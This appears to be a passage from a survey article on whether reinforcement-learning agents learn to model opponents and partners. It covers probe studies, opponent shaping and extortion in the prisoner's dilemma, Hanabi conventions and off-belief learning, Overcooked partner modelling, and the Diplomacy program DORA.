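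When the opponent changed, the network adapted within about 20 rounds. A simple count of heads minus tails would adapt far more slowly. After 150 rounds against an opponent that plays heads 70% of the time, the count would be about 60, and it would take another 150 rounds against an opponent that plays heads 30% of the time to return to zero. The network must therefore have discarded or discounted old evidence. It did better than an untrained network against all eight classes of opponent, and about as well as networks trained on a single class.

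A linear probe on the hidden state was 95% accurate after 20 rounds, and 100% after 50, at identifying which of the three training classes the network was facing. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. The same probe still worked after the network had played 450 rounds against other opponents, so the network represented each class the same way whenever it came up.

Ostrow and colleagues then changed only the part of the hidden state that the probe reads, moving it to the values typical of a different class. The win rate fell to chance. None of the directions they changed feeds directly into the network's choice of side, so the change must have affected play through later computation.

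A network that had only been disrupted would also fall to chance, and Ostrow and colleagues don't report a control with a random change of the same size. They also don't report whether the network switched to the reply that suits the class they moved it to. An agent moved to "bias detector" should start choosing at random, because that is the best play against that class, and it would then win half its rounds, as a disrupted network would.

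Ostrow (2022), in an earlier abstract on this work, *Neural Representations of Opponent Strategy Support the Adaptive Behavior of Recurrent Actor-Critics*, reported that adaptive play emerged during training together with the ability to read the opponent's type from the network. Neither report includes a probe of an untrained network. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues did probe an untrained version of their own agents, and in Kuhn poker the probe's accuracy stayed near chance, so the information about the opponent in that game came from training. It appeared even in a component trained only to predict the agent's own future rewards.

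Ostrow and colleagues also studied how the network handled the 193 opponents it had never met. They averaged its hidden state against each opponent and measured how far this average was from the averages for the training opponents. For 129 opponents, it was very close to the average for a particular training opponent, so the network probably reused a reply it already knew. For 42, it was far from the averages for every training opponent and for the best-fitting member of the linear-combination class. The network seems to have treated the remaining 22 as new members of that class.

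The hidden states for the 42 unfamiliar opponents varied along the same few directions as those for the training opponents, but often lay near the edges, where the training opponents' states rarely fell. Ostrow and colleagues suggest tentatively that the network was combining what it had learned about several opponents, though they measured only distances here. The intervention covered only the training classes, so nobody has shown that the network's estimate drives its play against new opponents.

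In their abstract, Ostrow and colleagues call the result a basic theory of mind. The network learned to infer what type of strategy it faced, but most of the training opponents had no beliefs to represent. Only the bias detectors made predictions about the network, and since random play is the best reply to them, the network gained nothing by tracking what they expected. Researchers have trained agents with diverse partners in cooperative games such as Overcooked, but Ostrow and colleagues did not train the same network on a cooperative version of their game, so they can't tell whether competition contributed to the result or the variety of opponents was enough.

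### Exploiting an opponent that learns

An opponent can influence an agent that adapts to it. The standard example is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a mixed-motive game that two players repeat for many rounds. In one common version, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. If both cooperate, each gains 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. In a single round, defecting earns a player more whatever the other player does.

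Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each time a player cooperates, that player loses 1 point and the other gains 2. One player, the extorter, cooperates with probability 5/7 if the other player cooperated in the last round, and defects if he defected. Each time he cooperates, he loses 1 point and gains 2 × 5/7 = 10/7 on average in the next round. If he adapts, he therefore learns to cooperate every time and earns 3/7 per round. The extorter then gains 2 points and loses 5/7 on average, so she earns 9/7, three times as much as he does and more than the 1 she would get from mutual cooperation. William Press and Freeman Dyson described a family of such strategies in 2012.

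The extorter's rule depends only on her opponent's last move, so she doesn't need to know what he believes or what type of player he is. The rule works because he is learning, and it gains her nothing against a player who always defects. Extortion is therefore evidence that an agent has learned to exploit its opponent's adaptation, but only weak evidence that it models the opponent.

Computer scientists call the deliberate version opponent shaping, meaning that an agent chooses its behavior partly to steer what the other agent learns. Let $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ be the first agent's expected reward when the two agents' parameters are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. A naive learner adjusts $\theta_1$ to increase $V_1$ as if $\theta_2$ were fixed. A method from 2018 called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) instead increases

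$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the opponent's next learning step and $\eta$ is the size of that step. Since $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, the agent takes into account how its own play will change the opponent. This is modeling at recursion depth 1, but the designers built it in, and the agent needs the opponent's parameters, rewards and learning rule.

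*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) drops the explicit model of the opponent. Its learner works on a slower timescale, choosing a whole policy for the next stretch of play, letting the opponent update, and trying to maximize its reward over many such updates. In Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid, the learner sees only the effects of the opponent's past actions. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), agents trained with this method rediscovered Press and Dyson's extortion strategies on their own.

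Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, went further by training the learning rule itself. After each match of 20 rounds, a small network updates the agent's policy based on the agent's record of play, including how often the opponent cooperated in each situation, but without access to the opponent's policy or rewards. When the agent plays a naive learner, both start by cooperating in about half the rounds. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperates in 92.9% of rounds and the shaping agent in 16.4%.

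Lee and colleagues then reran these games with the shaping agent fixed at its final policy from the first match on. The naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the earlier cooperation had come from the changes in the agent's policy over time.

The agent also learned to cooperate with copies of itself, doing so in 99.8% of the final rounds. This is less impressive because, during that part of the training, Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of both copies' rewards, which in effect made it a common-payoff game. In Coin Game, the discovered rule was ordinary reinforcement learning with no shaping.

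While all these methods target the opponent's policy, *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) targets its beliefs, assuming that the opponent updates them by a version of Bayes' rule. The agent predicts several updates ahead and chooses actions that shift the beliefs to its advantage, toward either cooperation or confusion. This worked in controlled mixed-motive games but was less reliable in richer games with hidden roles. Like LOLA, it shows what an agent can do with a model of the other agent's mind, but not whether training alone would produce such a model.

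### From identifying opponents to cooperating with them

Most shaping methods assign agents fixed roles as naive learner or shaper. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), for example, the naive language model updates after every episode, while the shaper updates only after seeing several of these changes. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that training against a varied pool of opponents makes these fixed roles unnecessary.

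Their agents play the iterated prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds, with the payoffs described above. Each agent plays half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a scripted player. The scripted player is defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent receives no input identifying which kind of opponent it has.

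The agent can again infer a scripted player's strategy by counting. If the opponent has cooperated in three of the four rounds that followed mutual cooperation, the best estimate of its probability of cooperating in that situation is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or two thirds, because all values were equally likely beforehand. The agent needs these estimates because it should defect against a player who ignores its choices and cooperate with one who reliably repays cooperation.

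Weis and colleagues trained agents in two ways. One was a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts the policy toward actions that earned more than expected. The other trained a network to predict the next action, the opponent's response and the reward. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and becomes more likely to choose the action with the higher predicted reward. With both methods, learning agents ended up cooperating with each other.

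The researchers then ran the process in stages to find out why:

1. They trained an agent only against scripted players. It learned to identify each one during the episode and move to the best response, without any change to its weights.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. It cooperated less than its victim and took the larger share of the reward.
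3. They let two extorters play each other and continue learning. Each pushed the other toward more cooperation, first within episodes and then, through the weight updates, across them.

The extortion rule from the earlier example shows why the last stage can lead to cooperation. If both players use it, each responds to cooperation by cooperating only five times in seven, and neither cooperates again after a mutual defection, so cooperation dies out and both earn nothing. If one of them switched to cooperating every time, that player would earn 3/7 per round. Each extorter therefore has a reason to become more generous, and the more generous both are, the longer cooperation lasts.

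The first stage is the most relevant to whether competition produces opponent modeling, because the agent learned to infer the strategies of scripted players that have no goals and don't learn. It needed varied opponents and a reward that depended on the right reply, but not a rival that was trying to beat it.

Weis and colleagues also removed the need for inference in two ways. In one version, they gave the agent the scripted player's five probabilities at the start of the episode and marked learning agents with a blank label. In the other, they removed the scripted players and also replaced the pretraining games for the prediction-based agents. Both times the agents collapsed into mutual defection.

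These results fit the extortion account, but uncertainty about the opponent could also explain them. Without labels, an agent that meets another learner can't at first rule out that it is facing a scripted player who repays cooperation, so it may cooperate to keep such a partner. A label removes that doubt. In games from early in the mixed training, Weis and colleagues observed that agents tried to extort their opponents at the start of an episode and then cooperated more, which favors their extortion account. The agents trained by standard reinforcement learning were also less stable. In the staged experiment, some pairs began to cooperate and later went back to defecting.

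The evidence is entirely behavioral. Weis and colleagues did not probe hidden states, so they have not shown in what form the agents store an opponent's strategy, or whether their play depends on this stored information. The prediction-based agents were trained to forecast the opponent's moves, so it is not surprising that they would have some model of the opponent. The other agents learned to adapt from reward alone, so they are more interesting to probe.

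*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) also found that labels can hurt cooperation, but for a different reason. In the experiment, 32 agents chose partners for the prisoner's dilemma. When each agent saw only the other's last action, adding an identity number cut mutual cooperation to below 30% of interactions. Defectors learned to exploit particular cooperators, while each cooperator had to learn to retaliate against many different defectors. When agents saw the last five or ten actions, the identity number no longer made a significant difference.

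Variety had the opposite effect when Son and colleagues drew each agent's opponents at random from its neighbors in a network. Agents in densely connected networks, who met more different opponents, mostly ended in mutual defection. They remembered only the opponent's last action and met a new opponent before they could learn anything about the previous one, so a larger pool only made reciprocity less likely. In a varied pool, inferring what an opponent will do helps an agent only if it plays the same opponent long enough, and remembers enough, to use what it infers.

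### The argument that attention performs the inference

None of these experiments shows how a network turns a record of play into an estimate of the opponent. *Attention as Natural Gradient*, a 2026 position paper, proposes an answer for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes a sequence in layers of attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions. The paper argues that a transformer stores a set of typical opponents and that its attention weights are its beliefs about which one it faces. Each layer would improve these beliefs by one step of mirror descent, an optimization method suited to quantities that must stay positive and sum to 1.

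If $b_g$ is the current belief in prototype $g$, $s_g$ is the evidence for it and $\eta$ is the step size, one step of mirror descent gives

$$b_g' = \frac{b_g\, e^{\eta s_g}}{\sum_k b_k\, e^{\eta s_k}}$$

In the matching pennies example, the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 in each type. For each type, the evidence from one head is the probability that the type gives to heads, divided by the average over both types. This is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for the type that favors heads and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for the other. After three heads, the totals are 4.2 and 1.8. With a step size of 1, the odds are $e^{4.2-1.8}$, or about 11 to 1, so the agent's belief in the type that favors heads is 92%. Bayes' rule gives 93%.

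*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) provides the mathematical support. Its task has no opponents. Each symbol in a sequence depends on one of the few symbols before it, and hidden weights determine how often that is the last symbol, the one before that, and so on. The network has to estimate these weights from a single sequence.

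D'Angelo and Flammarion constructed a three-layer transformer that does this. The first layer scores how well each earlier position explains each symbol, the second averages the scores over the sequence, and the third converts the averages into weights. They proved that the result is exactly one step of mirror descent, and that it closely matches the Bayesian estimate as long as the evidence is weak. Transformers they trained from scratch made similar predictions and had similar attention patterns. On longer sequences, a single step was less accurate than the Bayesian estimate, and a trained five-layer transformer did about as well as two steps of mirror descent.

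This does not carry over directly to opponents. In D'Angelo and Flammarion's task, the sequence draws a new influential position at every step. The equivalent opponent would choose a prototype again each round, in unknown proportions. After three heads in a row, a Bayesian observer would estimate that such an opponent uses the heads-favoring prototype 68% of the time, and the one-step method with the step size from their proof gives 69%. If the opponent instead keeps one type throughout the game, the probability that it is the heads-favoring type is 93%. A transformer would have to learn a much larger step for such opponents, and their experiments did not test this.

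For a fixed type, Bayes' rule already has the form of the equation above, with a step size of 1 and the sum of the log probabilities as the evidence. Any agent that infers its opponent's type well will therefore look as if it were doing mirror descent. The substantive claim is that attention layers carry out the updates, and the position paper's abstract reports no experiments on this. The two experiments on varied pools don't test this claim, because both Ostrow and colleagues and Weis and colleagues used recurrent networks without attention. Sobotka and colleagues decoded opponents' habits from transformers' hidden states, but many other ways of counting past moves would produce the same result.

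Researchers could test the proposal by training a transformer on the pool of opponents that Weis and colleagues used. If the proposal is right, the attention weights in some layer should track the Bayesian probability of each opponent type from round to round, and changing those weights to match a different type should make the agent switch to the reply that suits that type.

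## Models of partners in agents trained to cooperate

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player a minimum payoff whatever her opponent does. Equilibrium strategies in common-payoff games offer no such guarantee, so a player may need to know more about a teammate than a poker player needs to know about a rival. Agents that train with copies of themselves usually avoid this need by developing habits that all the copies share.

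### Why it matters which equilibrium a partner plays

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road in a place without traffic rules. Each driver keeps left or keeps right. If they make the same choice, they pass each other and both get 1. Otherwise they collide and both get −1. "Both keep left" and "both keep right" are equilibria. If the other driver keeps left with probability $p$, keeping left earns on average

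$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-1) = 2p - 1$$

and keeping right earns $1 - 2p$. The right choice depends entirely on $p$. If half of all drivers are used to each side and an agent can't tell which kind it is meeting, it earns 0 on average whatever it does. If it knows, it always earns 1. The value of knowing the other agent is therefore 1.

The equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable, so a player gains nothing by learning which one the opponent follows. Partly for this reason, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed the cooperative card game Hanabi as a test for AI.

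Some cooperative equilibria are worse than others. Bard and colleagues mention one in which nobody sends useful signals or pays attention to signals. No player can improve matters alone, because the others ignore anyone who starts to signal.

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) use a small game that adds a safe option. Both players receive the number in the table.

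| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B | Partner picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picks A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent picks B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent picks C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Players who train together settle on A or on B and earn 2. If researchers then pair players from different teams at random, half the pairs choose the same letter and earn 2, and the other half earn −2, for an average of 0. An agent that doesn't know its partner's habit should pick C and earn 1, but an agent that knows the habit can match it and earn 2.

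In self-play, the agent can earn a reward of 2 every time without observing its partner, because the partner is a copy that behaves the same way.

### Agents with favorite landmarks

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, looked for partner modeling in a game where three agents have to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. All three get the same reward. Each agent's network receives 14 numbers: its own speed and position, and the positions of the landmarks and the other agents relative to itself. The network has no memory, so its output depends only on the current input.

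After 100,000 training games, the researchers froze the agents and recorded 4,000 more games. For each of the 25 steps in a game, they trained a linear probe to predict from one agent's hidden state which landmark each of the others would end up covering. Probes on the first of the network's two layers were right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The extended journal version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), reports 55–80%. Probes on the raw input stayed near chance, so the network had computed information about its teammates' targets.

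The network may have computed something simple. An agent usually goes to a landmark near it, and a network layer can compare distances, which a linear probe on coordinates cannot do. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that this is why the probe beats chance at the first step, before any agent has moved. Such a network can predict where a teammate will go without representing anything particular to that teammate. Matiisen and colleagues also did not change the hidden state, so it is unknown whether the agents used the information. An agent needs to know only whether its own landmark will be free, not which teammate will go to which of the others.

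These figures come from agents whose order the researchers shuffled before every training game. Under the standard training method, the agents had developed favorite targets, so a probe or a teammate could predict the third agent's target almost perfectly by always giving the same answer.

The researchers tested how much the agents relied on these favorites by replacing two of the three agents with scripts that each always went to a fixed landmark. The remaining agent had to take whichever landmark was left. In the training run shown in the table, the agent and its usual teammates covered all three landmarks in 48% of games.

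| Agent | Favorite landmark | How often it covered its favorite with its usual teammates | Team success when only its favorite was free | Team success when only its least favorite was free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Landmark 1 | 74% | 65% | 3% |
| 2 | Landmark 2 | 75% | 75% | 2% |
| 3 | Landmark 3 | 99% | 78% | 2% |

The scripts were reliable partners, so the team did better than usual when the agent's favorite was free, but it almost always failed when only the agent's least favorite was free. An agent that watched where the others were going could have succeeded in both cases. Over five training runs, standard agents succeeded in 55% of games with their usual teammates and 31% with the scripts. Agents trained with shuffling, which makes fixed roles impossible, succeeded in 43% and 40%, respectively, nearly closing the gap.

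The same thing happens in a game where agents are rewarded only for predicting one another. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) designed this game for *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*. Every round, each of four agents sees what two of the others did in the previous round, then picks an action and predicts what the other three will pick. The team's reward is the accuracy of these predictions. Agents with memory scored 9.97, close to the best possible, but agents that received no input also scored about 9. During training, all four had settled into fixed patterns of action, which were stored in each agent's weights.

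Tessera and colleagues then replaced two of the four agents with scripts, and the scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8, with or without memory. Finally, they trained new agents from scratch alongside two scripted partners. Each script cycles through the actions and repeats each one a fixed number of times, for example 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, but starts every game at a random point in the cycle. Agents with memory learned to infer each partner's position in its cycle, agents without memory did worse, and agents without input failed. The networks and rewards were the same as before, so the networks had been able to model partners all along, but cooperative self-play had not produced modeling because the partners were so easy to predict.

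### Conventions in Hanabi

Shared habits only divide up the work in the landmark game, but in Hanabi they also carry information. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, numbered 1 to 5. The players work together to build one stack per color in ascending order and score a point for each card they add, up to 25. Everyone sees the others' cards but not their own. On her turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or give a hint, which names a color or a number and points out all the matching cards in a teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and a discard restores one. The third failed play ends the game.

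Bard and colleagues calculate that players can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell everybody both the color and the number of the 25 cards they need to play. Players therefore have to read more into a hint than it literally says. One example is an advanced move called the finesse. Suppose that the red stack is empty, that the white stack needs a 2, and that Dana, Emil and Flora play in that order. Dana tells Flora that one of her cards is a 2. Flora will assume that it is the white 2 and play it. Emil can see that it is the red 2, which would fail, so he asks himself why Dana would mislead Flora. The hint makes sense only if Emil holds the red 1 and plays it first. He plays his newest card, which is the red 1, and Flora can then play the red 2, so Dana's one hint gets two cards played.

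Emil attributes to Dana a belief about what Flora will infer, which is recursion depth 2. But he could instead have memorized a rule, such as "if a teammate gets a hint that would make her fail, play your newest card", and followed it without thinking about anyone's beliefs. Conventions can even be arbitrary. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of agents that use a hint of "blue" to tell the partner to play the first card from the left, whatever its color.

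Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much hints convey beyond their literal content. For each card played, they calculated the chance that the play would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. For example, suppose hints show that a card is red or blue and numbered 2 to 5, the red stack has reached 1, and the blue stack has reached 3. If eight unseen cards fit these hints and three of them are playable (one red 2 and two blue 4s), the literal chance of failure is 5/8. In 425 games between people on the website hanab.live, the average literal chance of failure was 31.4%, but only 5.3% of plays failed.

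Fukushima and colleagues prove that the two numbers would agree in the long run if partners' choices revealed nothing beyond their literal content, the shuffle was fair, and players used only what the game shows them. The difference of 26 percentage points is therefore good evidence that the choice of hint carried extra information. But it doesn't show that the player who received the hint reasoned about intentions, since a scripted player that plays whichever card its partner points out reached a gap of 15.5 points with a partner that hints playable cards.

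Self-play agents develop such conventions on their own and get close to the maximum score. Some methods add an explicit belief about the hidden cards. The Bayesian Action Decoder, from 2019, keeps an estimate that all players can compute from public events, and updates it with each teammate's choice of action. Ataraxos, which combines self-play with a learned belief network and search, holds the records that Sokota and colleagues report for all team sizes:

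| Players | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.65 | 78% |
| 3 | 24.86 | 90% |
| 4 | 24.85 | 88% |
| 5 | 24.41 | 58% |

The scores rose with each additional player who used search. The assumption that other players think like the agent itself was only an approximation for Ataraxos's belief network in Stratego, but it was nearly true in these Hanabi teams because all the players shared the same trained networks. The record scores therefore show how well agents can interpret teammates whose habits they already know.

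These agents may not need to remember much about their teammates either. Tessera and colleagues found that a memoryless network scored about as well as a recurrent one in two-player Hanabi, although their version of the game showed agents the entire discard pile.

### Playing with strangers

Researchers test whether conventions carry over by pairing agents from separate training runs, which they call cross-play. Agents trained by ordinary self-play score much lower in this test. With the standard learning method that Forkel and colleagues used, two-player teams scored 24.51 with their own partners and 15.45 in cross-play. Four-player teams scored 24.59 with their own partners and 0.31 in cross-play.

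Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, attack the problem by controlling what agents read into each other's actions. An agent interprets past actions as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen them, but assumes that everyone will use the policy it is learning, $\pi_1$, from now on. The value of its situation is then

$$V(h_i) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_i, \pi_0)\; V_{\pi_1}(h)$$

where $h_i$ is everything player $i$ has seen, $h$ is a complete history including the hidden cards, $P(h \mid h_i, \pi_0)$ is how likely that history would be if everyone had followed $\pi_0$, and $V_{\pi_1}(h)$ is the reward to expect from there if everyone follows $\pi_1$. At the first level, $\pi_0$ picks actions at random. A random player's choice says nothing about what she knows, so the agent uses only facts that the action itself reveals. If a teammate points to a green card, the agent learns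 that the card is green and nothing more.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, share all rewards. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can switch a lamp on or leave it off, remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet too, which lowers the reward by 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can then guess the pet, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or end the game for 0.5.

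- *Self-play* leads to a lamp code, such as "on" for dog, and earns 10. About half of the separate runs choose the opposite code, so in cross-play the pairs earn 10 or −10.
- *The best response to a random partner* is for Alice to end the game. If she removed the barrier, a random Bob would earn 0.17 on average with his move, which doesn't cover the cost of 5.
- *Off-belief learning* leads Alice to remove the barrier. Bob ignores the lamp, because he treats it as random, but he can trust his eyes. Alice expects him to guess correctly from then on, and they earn 5 in self-play and in cross-play.

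In Hanabi, an agent cannot see its own hand and has to guess what it holds. Hu and colleagues first trained a belief network on games played by a policy $\pi_0$. At each learning step, the agent sampled a possible hand from this network, simulated the next moves as if it held that hand, and learned from the simulated reward. The resulting level 1 agent then served as the new $\pi_0$ for training a level 2 agent, and so on. A level 2 agent that sees its partner pass up an apparently good move infers that the partner probably knows a reason not to make it.

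The table gives average scores in two-player games. The last column shows scores in games with a program that imitates human players. SAD is a strong self-play method, but its agents had a different network design, so their scores are not exactly comparable. Other-Play trains agents with partners for whom the colors are randomly relabeled, which rules out conventions that single out a color.

| Method | Own partner | Cross-play | Human-imitating partner |
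|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

A level 1 agent draws no conclusions from why its partner acted, yet it scores almost 21 points. Level 4 agents score 3.2 points more, which roughly measures how much two-player teams gain by interpreting each other's choices. Fukushima and colleagues' own measure also rose with level, from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Agents at higher levels played cards that looked riskier on the literal evidence, but their plays failed less often.

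Forkel and colleagues found a simpler remedy. Many learning methods give agents a small bonus for keeping their choices random during training. In the game with options A, B and C, a large enough bonus keeps both players from committing to A or B, so each does best on average with C. After training, each player always takes its most probable action. The researchers prove that, in an idealized form of learning, a large enough bonus leads to the same strategy from every starting point. In Hanabi, a bonus five times larger raised cross-play scores from 15.45 to 24.45 for two players and from 0.31 to 24.10 for four, while scores with familiar partners fell by at most 0.25.

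The bonus can also prevent good cooperation. If removing the barrier in the game with the pet reduces the reward by 8, a reliable pair could still get 2. But Bob's random choices during training make him unreliable, so Alice learns to end the game for a reward of 1.

Both remedies work by leading separate training runs to the same conventions, and the agents paired as "strangers" in cross-play learned by the same method. Neither remedy requires an agent to find out during a game whom it is playing with. Hu and colleagues point out that people adapt to each other within a game, which off-belief learning does not capture.

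### Learning a partner's abilities in Overcooked

An agent has to learn about its partner during play if its training partners differ and no single way of playing suits them all. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) creates these conditions in a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make soup together. The partner can put ingredients in the pot or serve the finished soup. The researchers set its speed at each job separately, from one action per step to one every nine steps. The agent works at a medium speed and has an extra action that tells the partner which job to do.

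The agent is a recurrent network that gets rewards for delivered soup and, early in training, for intermediate steps such as adding ingredients. It has no component dedicated to modeling partners. With partners it had not met in training, it delivered more soup than a memoryless network, and more than a recurrent network trained with a single partner. It was also more consistent in matching partners to the job they did faster.

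Mon-Williams and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the partner's two speeds from the hidden state. At the start of a game the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, and they improved as the game went on. Three training conditions gave different results:

- The probes were most accurate for agents that trained with varied partners and could assign the partner's job.
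- They were less accurate for agents that could assign the job but had trained with a single partner.
- They were least accurate for agents that trained with varied partners but could not assign the job.

Control over who does which job matters because it makes knowing a partner's abilities more useful. If one partner is fast at cooking and another at serving, an agent that assigns jobs should treat them differently. An agent without that control has much less use for the information. When the researchers made the agent itself faster, it similarly settled on a way of playing that ignored its partner's abilities.

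The results from the second condition are a reason for caution about the probes. An agent trained with only one partner gains nothing by measuring partners' speeds, yet its hidden state contained more information about them than that of an agent trained with many. Part of what the probes found may therefore be an ordinary record of recent events, which any recurrent network keeps. A probe on an untrained recurrent network would have measured this part. The probes were also trained and tested on games with the same partners, so a probe could have learned to recognize particular partners rather than speed in general.

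In another experiment, the researchers swapped the partner halfway through the game for one with the opposite strengths. Soup production fell and then recovered, and the agent, which had trained with occasional swaps, moved the new partner to the other job. Its hidden states moved toward those it had in games with partners like the new one. The change of jobs shows that the agent responded to the partner's abilities, but not that the information the probes decoded caused the response.

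Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained blind agents, which perceive only their own square, their orientation and what they are holding. They trained with partners they couldn't see, whose competence ranged from nearly perfect to completely random. With new partners, these agents delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for a blind agent trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory. The comparison with the memoryless agent is weak because a blind agent also needs memory to find its way around the kitchen. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is better evidence that varied partners taught the agents to adapt.

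All this evidence comes from decoding and behavior, and the researchers did not intervene on the hidden state. They propose starting an agent with its memory from an earlier game to see whether it adapts faster to the same partner. A more direct test would shift the hidden state from "faster at cooking" to "faster at serving" and check whether the agent reassigns its partner. The probe results alone reach only the "decodable" grade, because the probes may be picking up the recurrent network's ordinary record of events.

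### Whether competition is necessary

The Overcooked agents learned to infer what another agent was like and adjust to it without ever having a rival. Agents therefore don't need competition to learn to model others, at least their abilities and habits. None of these experiments shows that a cooperative agent learned from reward alone to represent its partner's beliefs. The higher levels of off-belief learning come closest, but the designers built in each step of reasoning.

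The weaker claim that competition produces more modeling than cooperation does is still open, because none of these researchers trained the same agents on a competitive version of the same game. One reason to expect a difference is that teammates benefit from being predictable, so cooperating learners drift toward fixed conventions, as the agents with favorite landmarks did, whereas a competitor that settles into a pattern gives its opponent something to exploit. But competition can also remove the reason to model an opponent. At equilibrium in matching pennies, both players choose at random, so neither has a pattern to predict.

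## Predicting other players' intentions in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy combines the rivalry of poker with the teamwork of Hanabi. Only one player can win outright, but players rarely get far without help from a rival, so each must predict who will cooperate and who will attack. Some Diplomacy programs learned without human data and others relied on it heavily, so comparing them shows where their predictions of other players come from.

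### Why no strategy is safe against everyone

In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power on a map of 75 regions. Thirty-four of the regions are supply centers, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, every player writes one order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring region, support another unit or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across water. An attack succeeds only if it has more support than the defense. Units can support those of other players, so two allies can take a region that neither could take alone. In the full game, players negotiate privately in pairs before each turn, and they can promise anything because the rules don't enforce agreements.

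Many games end before anyone reaches 18 centers. A common rule then gives player $i$, who holds $C_i$ centers, the score

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

For example, if five survivors hold 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centers, the leader scores 100/250, or 40%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. The scores always add up to 100%, so the game is zero-sum overall, but any two players can gain together at the expense of the others.

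Suppose France can attack either of two regions, each defended by one unit, and Germany can support one of the two attacks. France's attack succeeds, by two units to one, only if Germany supports it. The attack succeeds half the time if Germany has to guess which region France will attack, and every time if Germany knows France's plan. The value of knowing the plan is therefore half the value of the region.

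In Diplomacy, as in other games with more than two players, an equilibrium strategy doesn't protect a player, because two rivals who agree to attack a third can badly damage it no matter how it plays.

### DORA, which learned only from itself

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained without human games to play no-press Diplomacy, the version in which players don't talk. One neural network estimates each player's final score from a position, and another proposes plausible orders. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so DORA considers only a sample for each player. It computes an approximate equilibrium among the sampled orders, using a method related to the regret minimization in poker programs. It also changes some orders for neighboring units to look for better results. Then it plays its part of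 the equilibrium and trains both networks on the outcome.

DORA predicts the orders of all the other players because its designers built a search that requires them. It assumes that everyone else plays as it does.

In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. Its strategy was still far from an exact equilibrium, since an opponent trained to exploit it won 90.5% of games.

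The researchers ran seven-player games with one copy of one program and six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, combines search with networks trained on human games. The "human-started" agent began with networks trained on human games and then learned by self-play. During self-play training, its proposals always came from the human-trained network.

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's average score |
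|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

The games between the two DORA runs are the most informative because the runs differed only in their random starting point. Each did badly among copies of the other, and a general lack of skill can't explain that. The runs had learned the conventions of their own populations, such as which ally attacks and which supports, and those conventions didn't match. The same thing happens to Hanabi agents from separate training runs.

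DORA also predicted human players' orders poorly. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured how often the order a program rated most likely for a unit matched the human player's choice. DORA matched it 29.1% of the time, and the human-started agent matched it 37.8% of the time.

### Staying close to human play

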